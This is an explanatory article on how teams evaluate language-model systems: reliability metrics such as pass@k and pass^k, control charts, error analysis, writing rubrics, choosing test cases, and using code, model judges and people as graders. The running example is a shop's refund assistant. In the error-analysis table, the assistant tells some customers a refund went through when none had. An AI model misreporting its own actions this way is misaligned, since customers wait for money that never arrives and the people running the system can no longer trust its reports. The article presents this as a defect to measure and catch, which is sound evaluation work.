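# How eval loops score AI output, gate releases and turn failures into regression tests

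## What an eval loop is and why inconsistent output is treated as a quality-control problem

An eval loop is a repeated procedure for controlling the quality of a language-model system's output. A team runs the system on a fixed set of inputs, scores the outputs against written criteria and uses the scores to decide whether to release a version. When a released version fails in use, the team turns the failure into a test that later versions must pass. The procedure draws on software testing and factory quality control. Quality control is needed because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so an unchanged system can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

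An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that answers refund questions. The shop refunds unused items within 30 days of delivery and faulty items within a year. The assistant, which runs on a language model, can look up an order, issue a refund of up to $100 and hand larger claims to staff. A customer writes that a $40 kettle delivered 40 days ago no longer heats, and asks for a refund. The assistant should issue it because the kettle is faulty, but it might wrongly apply the 30-day limit and refuse.

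The terms for testing such an assistant are fairly settled, though some vary between companies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an eval as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies scoring logic to what it produces. The kettle message and its success criteria make up one case, which the guide calls a "task". A suite is a collection of cases that the team runs and scores together. Each attempt at a case is a trial, and a trace is the full record of a trial or a live conversation, including every order lookup and refund command. A rubric sets out the scoring criteria in writing. A grader is the code, person or language model that applies those criteria, and a language model used as a grader is called a judge. The harness is the software that runs the cases, records the trials and collects the scores.

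### The loop and its two forms

One turn of the loop has six steps.

1. The harness runs the candidate, meaning the version that the team proposes to release, on every case in the suite, preferably several times each, and stores the traces.

2. Graders score each trial against the rubric. On the kettle case, code can check that a $40 refund now exists in the shop's records. Whether the message explained the refund clearly is a matter for a judge or a person.

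3. A gate turns the scores into a decision to release, hold or reject. The gate is a rule that the team fixed in advance, and it often compares the candidate with the baseline, the version now in use.

4. If the decision is to release, the candidate replaces the baseline and starts to answer customers.

5. The team observes the live system by reading traces, grading samples and following up complaints.

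6. Each failure that matters becomes a new case. If the assistant wrongly refused the kettle refund last month, the kettle case enters the suite as a regression test, which shows whether a known failure has returned or a known behaviour still works. A regression is a loss of quality on something that an earlier version did well.

The team then tests the next candidate on a larger suite. According to Anthropic, teams without such a procedure wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else got worse.

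These steps gate a new version of the system. A team can also gate each output while the customer waits. The assistant drafts a reply, a grader scores it, and the score determines whether the customer receives it, the assistant tries again or a member of staff takes over. When gating a version, the team has already defined success for every test case, and the scores estimate how often the new version will succeed. But when gating an output, the grader scores a reply to a question that nobody prepared for, usually without a reference answer.

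An output gate also doesn't change the underlying system. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark of six checking layers in which voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. A shop that installs such a gate may well send fewer wrong refusals without having a better assistant, and its staff will have to handle whatever the gate withholds.

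### What one good demonstration is worth

Suppose a manager tries the kettle question once and the assistant issues the refund. The manager has learned little about how reliable the assistant is. One that succeeds 95% of the time would very probably have issued the refund, but so would one that succeeds 75% of the time, and even one that succeeds 50% of the time would have had an even chance.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.75, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. At ten trials, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is 6%. The same assistant therefore looks nearly perfect or unfit for use, depending on which measure a team reports.

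The two measures come from different kinds of work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of policy-guided conversations by Yao and colleagues. A programmer can run ten generated programs against tests and keep one that works, so one success in ten is useful. The shop can't select answers this way, because each of its k trials is a different customer with the same broken kettle who sees only one answer. Some of these customers may compare answers, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. For all twenty such customers to get the right answer with 95% probability, the assistant needs a success rate of 99.7% per trial.

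There is a large gap between how often models succeed at a task at least once and how often they succeed every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as order changes and refunds in a shop, and ran each model 20 times on every task. A trial passed only if the final business records were correct, with nothing missing or extra. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but on all 20 attempts on 11%, with an average success rate of 52%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. Coding agents show a similar pattern in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where many scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) and pass^3 (all three succeed).

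The figures for Opus 5 also show why p^k does not apply to an average over a suite. If the model had had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. This sorting is more useful to the builder of the refund assistant than the average. A case that passes only sometimes suggests that the assistant can find the right answer but does so unreliably. If a case never passes, a piece of policy may be missing or, as Anthropic warns, the case itself may be broken so that no assistant could pass it.

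Estimates of pass^k need many trials. The usual method divides the number of ways to pick k trials from the successes by the number of ways to pick k from all trials. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulation framework for testing agents, applies this to 8 successes in 10 trials with k = 8. It gets 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too pessimistic, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The formula is right on average over many evaluations, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states for the matching pass@k formula. But with ten trials and k = 8, it can only return 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so any one result means little.

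### Software testing expects the same output

The last step of the loop, turning a failure into a permanent test, comes from conventional software engineering. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book based largely on his time managing IBM's OS/360 operating system, Brooks (1975) estimated that fixing one defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. In theory, he wrote, programmers must therefore rerun all earlier test cases after each fix. He called this regression testing and said it was very costly. He also cited an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT that bugs fixed in previous releases tend to reappear in a new one.

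The blogger nelhage compares the practice to a ratchet and says it works when the desired behaviour stays fairly constant, the whole suite must pass on every change, and every fixed bug gets a test. Under those conditions, the number of bugs that cannot return keeps growing. This assumes that a test gives the same result whenever the code is the same. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* distinguishes deterministic algorithms, which have one output per input, from probabilistic ones, which have several possible outputs.

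Requiring every test to pass doesn't work for the refund assistant. If it gets each of 50 independent cases right 95% of the time, the chance that all 50 pass in one run is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A team that insisted on a clean run would block an unchanged assistant more than nine times in ten. The team can also make the opposite error and accept a repair that does nothing. If the assistant mishandles the kettle case half the time, it will still pass a single rerun half the time after such a repair, and the programmer will close the ticket.

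Parts of the older method are still useful. Some requirements can be marked as clearly met or not met for every output, such as the requirement that a refund command be well-formed data. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends checking such requirements with fixed rules at every code merge, using 10 to 30 handcrafted inputs and aiming for a 100% pass rate.

### Factory quality control expects variation

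Manufacturers have long worked with processes that never give exactly the same result twice. AgentSPC's *Statistical process control for AI* recounts that in 1924 Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories was looking for a way to detect drift in a production process before it caused defects. He developed the control chart, which separates the ordinary variation in a process from a change that deserves investigation.

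University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the control limits for a proportion of defective items as p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual defect rate and n is the size of each sample. Suppose the shop's staff grade 200 randomly chosen conversations a day and have found over some months that 5% contain a defect. The square root is 0.0154, and three times that is 4.6 percentage points, so the control limits are about 0.4% and 9.6%, or between 1 and 19 defective conversations in a day's sample. If the count rises from 8 on Wednesday to 14 on Thursday, the staff have no reason to look for a cause, but they would if it reached 20.

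Setting the limits at three standard deviations keeps false alarms rare but makes the chart slow to detect a change. About 99.7% of sample proportions fall inside the limits while the process is stable, as eCampusOntario explains in an open textbook, so the shop can expect roughly one false alarm a year. But if the true defect rate rises from 5% to 8%, a day's sample crosses the upper limit only about 18% of the time, and the shop will wait five or six days on average for its first alarm. A day with no defects falls below the lower limit and is also worth checking, since the grader may have stopped catching errors. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* lists an unexplained jump in scores among its warning signs for that reason.

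Language-model output is treated as a quality-control problem because repeated runs on the same input give different results. A single output can't show how good the system is, so a team has to measure and improve a rate. Chrome for Developers describes a case in which someone reports a toxic output once and nobody can reproduce it. An assistant that fails 5% of the time on a given message will get through ten reruns without a failure 60% of the time, so discounting a fault because it doesn't reappear, as is usual in conventional debugging, can miss a real problem. It is more useful to estimate how often the failure occurs and ask whether the shop can accept that rate.

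Behaviour can also change when the team has edited nothing. Microsoft points to new prompts, changing data and model updates, and concludes that a release that passes today can fail tomorrow. Ordinary software has a similar problem when an outside component changes, but a team that uses another company's model and serves new customers every day faces it routinely. Sampling therefore has to continue after release, as it does on a production line.

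### Where a refund answer differs from a rod

According to AgentSPC, the same mathematics applies to language models. The formula does carry over, but its assumptions need checking. The chart assumes that defect counts follow a binomial distribution, as Minitab's *Methods and formulas for P Chart* notes. Whether one item is defective must therefore not depend on whether others are. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a deployed model's outputs are better viewed as parts of a dependent, adaptive process, because the model works from changing contexts and interacts with users and tools. This supports continued monitoring but makes the chart's simple limits less reliable. If one help page misstates the returns policy, it may cause fifteen wrong answers. Daily counts then vary more than the binomial formula allows, and alarms come too often.

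A deeper difference is that the quality of an answer can't be measured until someone defines it, whereas two inspectors who gauge the same steel rod will get nearly the same diameter. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the factory view to a language model that extracts facts from documents. They treat the model as a measurement system and propose testing it for correctness, for repeatability on the same document and for reproducibility across models. On automotive recall notices, human reviewers judged the extracted fields fully correct in 98.6% of 720 ratings. But even a field as plain as "manufacturer" needed a definition, since it might mean the company's full name, its abbreviation or both. Quality is harder to define for the refund assistant. The shop has to decide whether a correct refund with a curt message is a defect,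 and graders will then make some errors in applying that decision.

A consistent process can still be a bad one. An assistant that refused every refund would be perfectly repeatable. University of Minnesota Morris distinguishes control charts whose limits come from the process's own data from those whose limits come from a specified standard. If a shop's assistant has always gotten 5% of its answers wrong, limits based on that history will accept the same error rate indefinitely. A specified standard can also be wrong, and an answer that fails it may be better than one that passes, which isn't true of a rod that misses its specified diameter. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

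Defects in text also differ in severity. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success rate, 66.5% and 65.4%. But 2.0% of Opus 5's failures were mainly wrong changes to the business records, such as an update to the wrong record, compared with 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. That is about 0.7% of all Opus 5 trials and 2.9% of all GPT-5.4 trials, a fourfold difference that one overall defect rate would hide. On the shop's chart, a clumsy greeting and a refund paid on someone else's order would each count as one defect. Microsoft advises treating a failure that appears once and never repeats as noise, which is sensible for the greeting. The shop needs to count misdirected refunds separately, and one may be enough to hold a release even when the overall defect rate is well within its limits.

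## Writing the benchmark from real outputs

The shop can more easily decide what counts as a defect after reading what its assistant has already sent to customers. It collects traces, reads them and notes what is wrong, then groups the notes by type of failure and counts each type. It then writes a criterion for each type that matters and chooses test cases. The resulting rubric and test suite are the benchmark for every later version.

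### Reading and counting

Practitioners call this reading and counting "error analysis". Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe it as the most important activity in evals and take its methods from qualitative research.

The shop draws 100 conversations at random from the past month rather than starting from complaints, because a customer who is wrongly told that the 30-day limit applies may believe it and never complain. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by the same two teachers, lists more targeted ways to find bad traces, such as negative feedback or unusual length, and advises keeping some random traces in every batch. Counts from a targeted batch don't show how common a failure is.

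Someone who knows the returns policy reads each trace and writes a plain note on anything that makes the assistant less useful, such as "refused at 40 days, but the kettle is broken". The note leaves out the cause, which can wait until the shop has decided what to fix. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with only the first failure in each trace, because an early error often produces later ones. Lenny's Newsletter adds a pass or fail verdict for every conversation, with a reason for each verdict, including passes.

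The reader then sorts the notes into groups. Suppose 62 of the shop's conversations had no problem and the other 38 sorted as follows.

| First failure in the conversation | Traces | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a faulty item because of the 30-day limit | 11 | Writes a criterion |
| Asked for details the customer had already given | 9 | Writes a criterion |
| Did not say when the money would arrive | 7 | Adds a line to the assistant's instructions and counts again |
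| Told the customer that a refund had gone through when none had | 4 | Writes a criterion |
| Refunded a working item after 30 days | 3 | Writes a criterion |
| Handed staff a claim that the assistant could have settled | 3 | Waits for more examples |
| Sent a photo-upload link that fails on phones | 1 | Tells the web team |

Severity and cause matter as well as frequency. A false confirmation is less common than a repeated question, but it leaves a customer waiting for money that won't arrive. The missing payment dates are common, but nobody had told the assistant to give one. *AI Evals* recommends fixing missing instructions like this first, then building automated graders for failures that persist.

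The counts are rough. Eleven in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the shop can't tell whether wrong refusals are more common than repeated questions. Recording only the first failure in each conversation can also hide later ones, so the seven omitted payment dates are a minimum.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends reading at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. This is a sensible point to stop looking for common failures, but it can miss rare ones. If the assistant pays a refund on someone else's order once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. The shop should write a criterion for misdirected refunds anyway, because it already knows they are unacceptable.

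Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate the first 30 traces alone, since a language model's early guesses can bias the annotator. The model can then search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

A shop that hasn't launched its assistant has no traces to read. *AI Evals* suggests listing the ways requests vary, such as the item's condition, the days since delivery and the customer's mood. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand and has a model generate more. The model then turns each combination into a message, and the team runs the messages through the whole system. The resulting traces can reveal kinds of failure but not how often customers will encounter them.

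### From a kind of failure to a criterion

Anthropic considers a test case good if two subject experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. This standard also works for a grading criterion. Suppose the shop begins with the criterion "The assistant handles the refund request appropriately" and two experienced staff members grade the same 20 conversations without conferring. They agree on 13. One fails correct refunds that came with a curt message, and the other passes them.

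The shop moves tone to a separate criterion and tries "The assistant applies the returns policy correctly". On 20 new conversations the two agree on 17. In two of the others, the assistant explained the policy correctly but never issued the refund. In the third, the customer had dropped the kettle, and the graders disagreed about whether it was faulty. The next version settles both points:

*Applies when the customer reports a fault, mentions no accident or misuse, and received the item within the past year. Pass if, by the end of the conversation, the shop's records show a full refund for an item costing up to $100, or a handover to staff for a more expensive one. Otherwise fail.*

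On another 20 conversations the graders agree every time. They need new conversations for each version, because a criterion rewritten to settle 20 disputes will do well on those 20. Even perfect agreement on 20 conversations is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The criterion may also be wrong despite the agreement, since both graders may share a mistaken view of the policy.

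Many teams stop too early in this process. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 14 described refining broad qualities into something they could assess. One had turned "appropriate" into "appropriate tone and persona for context", which is narrower, but two experts could still easily disagree about it.

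### Pass or fail, and how many criteria

Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a five-point scale. They argue in *AI Evals* that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a change on the scale requires larger samples. The main objection to pass or fail is that a single verdict hides partial success. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and so does better than one that fails immediately. Several yes/no criteria can record that difference and show which step failed.

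Yes/no criteria can produce high agreement between reviewers. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers used them to grade models' answers to Brazilian university entrance questions and agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. They would have agreed on about 69% by chance, because one verdict was much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. Exam questions have fairly definite answers, so a shop grading tone would probably see less agreement.

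Some yes/no questions are also harder than others. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 judgments by the wording of the criterion. It reports disagreement on 28% of judgments where the criterion required critical analysis, and on 21.5% where it required something to be mentioned. As *Autorubric* notes, the comparison doesn't show that rewriting a criterion would make it more reliable.

A team that does need a scale could use 0 to 5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numeric scales and found that people and model judges agreed most closely on that one.

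The evidence for splitting one overall judgment into several criteria is mixed. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced an overall score for health advice with a tree of yes/no questions, and its automated grader's agreement with a panel of medical experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. But *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent benefit. In one comparison, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.54 with a single overall rubric and only 0.17 with separate criteria. The paper attributes such results partly to how the separate scores are combined. A shop that averages its scores could have the same problem. An assistant that is polite, clear and quick but refuses the refund would meet three of four criteria and score 75%.

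In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of students' answers also often agreed more on the total score than on individual criteria, because their differences partly cancelled out. A total may therefore be enough for ranking students, but the shop needs separate criteria to know what to repair, even if agreement on each is a little lower. It should test each criterion with two graders.

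### Whether to write a reference answer

A reference answer is an example of a correct response. *AI Evals* says that a team doesn't need one before reading traces. Writing one that early may narrow what the reader notices. This is compatible with Anthropic's recommendation to include one in each finished case, where it proves that the case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct solution.

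For the kettle case, the reference should be a complete trial that ends with a $40 refund in the records and a clear message to the customer. Graders shouldn't require later replies to match the wording of that message, because there are many good ways to tell a customer about a refund.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

The two graders at the shop learned what "appropriately" meant only by disagreeing over real conversations. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed something similar while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. Shankar later wrote the guides with Husain. Nine practitioners who had built on language models had up to 40 minutes to produce checks for a system that picked up to three well-known names out of a tweet and described each in a sentence. They worked with its outputs on 100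 tweets.

GPT-4 suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. It then wrote several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for a judge. While GPT-4 worked, participants graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen selected the checks that best matched those grades. Seven participants started with criteria and two chose to grade first.

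Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent. Shankar and colleagues named this pattern criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade. They concluded that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

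The study shows that people revise their criteria, but not that the revised criteria are better. A participant who moved from "all" to "most" might have understood the task better, or might have lowered their standards because of the system's mistakes. The study also had few participants, and they had little time. Most of their judging was on a task the researchers had chosen, and they may have had no firm views about it at the start. A shop with a written returns policy starts with more settled criteria.

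Later studies support the basic finding. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for tasks such as screening résumés and prioritising patients. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually rather than starting with a full rubric. Three of the EvalGen researchers worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent.

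Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) tested drift more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for a task, then revise or add to them after seeing three outputs. The human participants added criteria in response to errors. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it.

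But the experts had written much of their most specialised material, including exact limits for added sugar, before they saw any output. After seeing the outputs, all three groups shifted their criteria towards features the outputs happened to have, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Some of this is useful learning, but a rubric written only from outputs may reward whatever the current system already does. The models were especially prone to this, as their new criteria described what was present in the outputs, not what was missing or wrong. These were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

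Some apparent drift may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, but their ratings were only moderately repeatable. On a scale of 0 to 10, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. Refund decisions are simpler than research ideas, but a shop can check for inconsistency by slipping ten old conversations into a later batch and comparing the same person's verdicts.

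These findings bear on a disagreement about when to write a rubric. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls it a common mistake to write one before looking at any data, and *AI Evals* generally advises against writing evals before building a feature. Reviewers checking listed items may overlook problems that aren't on the list, such as a refund process that follows the policy but frustrates customers. Anthropic instead recommends using evals to define a planned capability before the system has it. It argues that two engineers can read the same specification differently and that an eval forces them to settle the difference.

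Each side is right about a different kind of criterion. The shop already knows its time limits and $100 ceiling, and should write those down before reading any outputs so that the assistant's usual behavior doesn't lead it to relax them. *AI Evals* makes the same exception for constraints where success is clear in advance. Criteria for clarity, tone and needless questions should wait until someone has read some conversations. One EvalGen participant who had started with criteria wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 outputs first.

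A rubric written before reading any traces is therefore a draft, and changing it means regrading earlier work. Suppose the shop's reader first notices repeated questions at trace 35 and finds five cases from there on. The first 34 traces contain four more, so the reader has to go back through them to get the correct count of nine. If a criterion changes after the suite is in use, the shop also has to regrade the baseline before comparing a candidate with it.

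### Choosing the cases

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect. Husain and Shankar report that suites often grow to 100 cases or more, partly because teams add failures they find later. Teams can also draw on more than single messages from real use. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, a maker of video-editing software, built a replayable eval from users' actual projects.

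The shop wrote criteria for four kinds of failure in its table, and these failures account for 27 conversations. It can turn each conversation into a test case by saving the customer's messages, the order record and the date. If it removes names and addresses to protect customers, it has to keep the delivery date and price, because the correct decision depends on them.

These 27 cases are badly unbalanced. Suppose the customer was owed a refund in all but the three where the assistant refunded a working item. An assistant that refunded everyone would make the right decision in 24 of 27 cases, or 89%. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. A model that always searched would score well on a suite containing only questions that need a search, so the team also included questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the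 right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

The shop therefore adds 13 cases in which the assistant should not issue a refund. One customer has a working kettle and changed her mind after 40 days. Another has a kettle that failed after 400 days, and a third has a faulty $140 coffee machine, a case the assistant should pass to staff. The shop can take some of these cases from the 62 conversations that went well. An assistant that refunds everyone now gets 24 of 40, or 60%. Reporting the two groups separately makes the problem obvious, because that assistant scores 100% on the cases that call for a refund and 0% on those that don't.

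Each case must also give the assistant a fair chance to pass. Anthropic notes that a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. An agent could therefore write a correct script and still fail. In a benchmark from METR, an evaluation organisation, the instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

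Customers can't be expected to state the shop's requirements, so the refund assistant must be able to find them elsewhere. If a criterion requires the reply to promise payment within five working days, that figure has to be in the assistant's instructions or the returns policy. A member of staff can check this by trying the case with only the information the assistant will have.

Finally, the shop holds back some cases, perhaps 10 of the 40, and doesn't consult them while it edits the assistant. Each time the team changes the instructions to fix a failure, the assistant becomes better suited to that case, and the score on the working cases gradually stops predicting how it will do on new ones. Near-identical cases belong in the same group. If a faulty kettle at 40 days is among the working cases and a faulty toaster at 41 days is held back, passing the toaster case is weak evidence that the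 assistant can handle new ones.

Ten held-back cases can reveal only a large gap in pass rates between the two sets. Suppose a candidate passes 28 of the 30 working cases but only 5 of the 10 held-back ones. If the two sets were equally hard, at least five of the seven failures would land among the held-back cases by chance less than 1% of the time, so the team has probably fitted its changes to the cases it could see. If the candidate had passed eight of the ten, the team could conclude very little. Once the team reads a held-back failure to fix it, that case joins the working set and the team needs a new held-back case to replace it.

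## Choosing graders: code, language models and people

The shop now has 40 cases and four criteria, and it needs graders to apply the criteria to every trial. Anthropic recommends using code wherever code can decide the question, a language model where it can't, and people sparingly, to check both.

Two of the shop's criteria concern refunds that should or shouldn't exist, and code can check those against the shop's records. Deciding whether the assistant asked for something the customer had already said requires reading the conversation, so a judge handles that criterion. To catch false confirmations, a judge decides whether the message tells the customer that a refund has gone through, and code checks whether the refund exists.

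### Code

Code can check an output in several ways. An exact match compares it with a stored answer, which works when only one form is acceptable, such as an order number. A schema check tests structure, such as whether a refund command contains an order number and an amount of no more than $100. A valid command can still refund the wrong order, so the shop also needs to check the final state of the system the assistant acted on, regardless of what the assistant wrote. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a booking, and the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

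In the kettle case, code checks for a $40 refund on the right order. It should also confirm that nothing else changed, or it will pass an assistant that issued the refund twice. Each trial has to start from a clean copy of the records. If an earlier trial's refund is still in the records, the next trial passes even if the assistant does nothing.

Code graders cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time. They typically fail by rejecting a good output in a form that their author didn't foresee. For example, a shop that searches replies for "$40" will fail one that promises "the full price of your kettle". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in.

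Code can grade less in live conversations than in the test suite, because a person or language model must first read the customer's message to determine which refund rule applies.

### Language models as judges

Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes three ways to use a language model as a judge. In direct scoring, the judge applies a criterion to one output, which suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a reply contradicts the returns policy. In reference-based scoring, it checks whether the output contains the same information as a reference answer, so someone has to write a reference for each case. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Yan considers pairwise comparison more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone.

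Chrome for Developers recommends using pairwise comparison to choose between two models, counting how often each model's output wins. But a win only means that one output is better than the other, so the judge will still pick a winner if both replies refuse the kettle refund.

The shop needs direct scoring for repeated questions. Its judge prompt might read:

```
You are grading a conversation between a customer and a shop's
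support assistant. Apply only the criterion below. Ignore the
assistant's tone and whether its refund decision was right.

CRITERION
The assistant does not ask for information that the customer has
already given.

PASS
The assistant never asks for a detail that the customer stated
earlier in the conversation. Asking the customer to confirm a
detail also passes, for example "Is this about the kettle?"

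The assistant fails if it asks even once for a detail the customer has already given, such as the order number, the item or the fault. It still fails if it later issues the refund.

UNKNOWN
You cannot tell what the customer had already given, for example
because part of the conversation is missing or the detail may be
in a photo. Do not guess.

Return only a JSON object with these fields, in this order:
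"customer_words": for FAIL, the customer's earlier statement,
    copied exactly; otherwise ""
"assistant_question": for FAIL, the repeated question, copied
    exactly; otherwise ""
"reason": one or two sentences
"verdict": "PASS", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN"

CONVERSATION
{the harness inserts the whole conversation here}
```

The judge gets the whole conversation because nobody can recognise a repeated question from one message. The two quotation fields let code confirm that the quoted words occur in the conversation and let a person check a verdict in seconds. The stated reason is weaker evidence because, as *Autorubric* warns, a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its verdict. Many model providers can force the output into a fixed structure. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by five judges, does this so that code can always read the verdict, though the verdict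 can still be wrong.

Anthropic recommends giving the judge an "unknown" option so that it doesn't invent an answer when it lacks information. The shop has to decide how to count the unknowns. Suppose the judge returns 30 passes, 4 fails and 6 unknowns on 40 conversations. The pass rate is 88% if the shop leaves the unknowns out and 75% if it counts them as fails. A member of staff can grade the unknowns when there are only six.

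Some cases need their own instructions. For each case, Chrome for Developers recommends adding a sentence to the judge's prompt to describe the behaviour to look for and the mistakes to avoid. It warns that these sentences take a lot of work to maintain.

Model judges are cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected about 5,000 verdicts from each of three lower-priced models, one criterion at a time, for roughly $1.80, $4.20 and $20. At those rates, judging two criteria on each of five runs of the shop's 40 cases would cost between 15 cents and $1.60, if its conversations are about as long as the texts in the study.

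They are also often wrong. On the study's two sets of yes/no criteria, for chemistry answers and health advice, the three judges matched the human labels on 70 to 80% of verdicts. Judges can also be inconsistent. In a spot check on rating scales, one repeated its earlier verdict on 71 of 82 items. Pooling several judges' verdicts didn't reliably beat the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The shop therefore has to compare its judge's verdicts with people's before relying on it.

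Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It did the same work for six cents and was significantly less accurate than a language-model judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons. A team using it would lose the quotations that make a verdict easy to check.

### One judgment per criterion

*Autorubric* makes a separate request for each criterion, rather than asking one judge for all the verdicts at once or for a single overall score. This is meant to reduce the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the verdict on another. For example, a judge that has just marked the shop's refusal of a refund as wrong may then mark a clear message as unclear.

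Judges do show this effect, but it may be no stronger than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly each judge's scores for different qualities of the same essay correlated, beyond what the study's baseline explained. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 judges, about the same as in the human group with the stronger halo. When judges and people rated under matched conditions, the study found no credible evidence that judges were worse, but it did not settle the question.

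Separate requests may not make verdicts much more accurate either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the comparison between language-model judges and Jev came out much the same whether the judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, which for the shop is less than about a dollar per run.

The stronger, practical argument is that separate verdicts show which criterion the judge gets wrong, as well as what to repair in the assistant, so the shop can rewrite that criterion's prompt without disturbing the others. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta built this way. Each judge returns a yes/no verdict with its reasoning, and separate code combines the verdicts, so the team can redefine success without changing the judges. All the judges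 use the same store of business facts, because otherwise two of them could grade the same conversation against different versions of the returns policy.

### People

An expert can decide questions that the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as whether a kettle damaged by a power cut counts as faulty. Expert verdicts are also the usual standard for checking a judge. To judge whether a message is clear, the shop may do better with reviewers who resemble its customers, because staff who know the policy can fill in whatever the message leaves out.

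Human graders are slow and expensive. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes three minutes per conversation, grading 200 conversations takes ten hours and costs $300. Most teams can afford this only for samples. Chrome for Developers suggests having people review a small random sample of the candidate's outputs as the last step before release.

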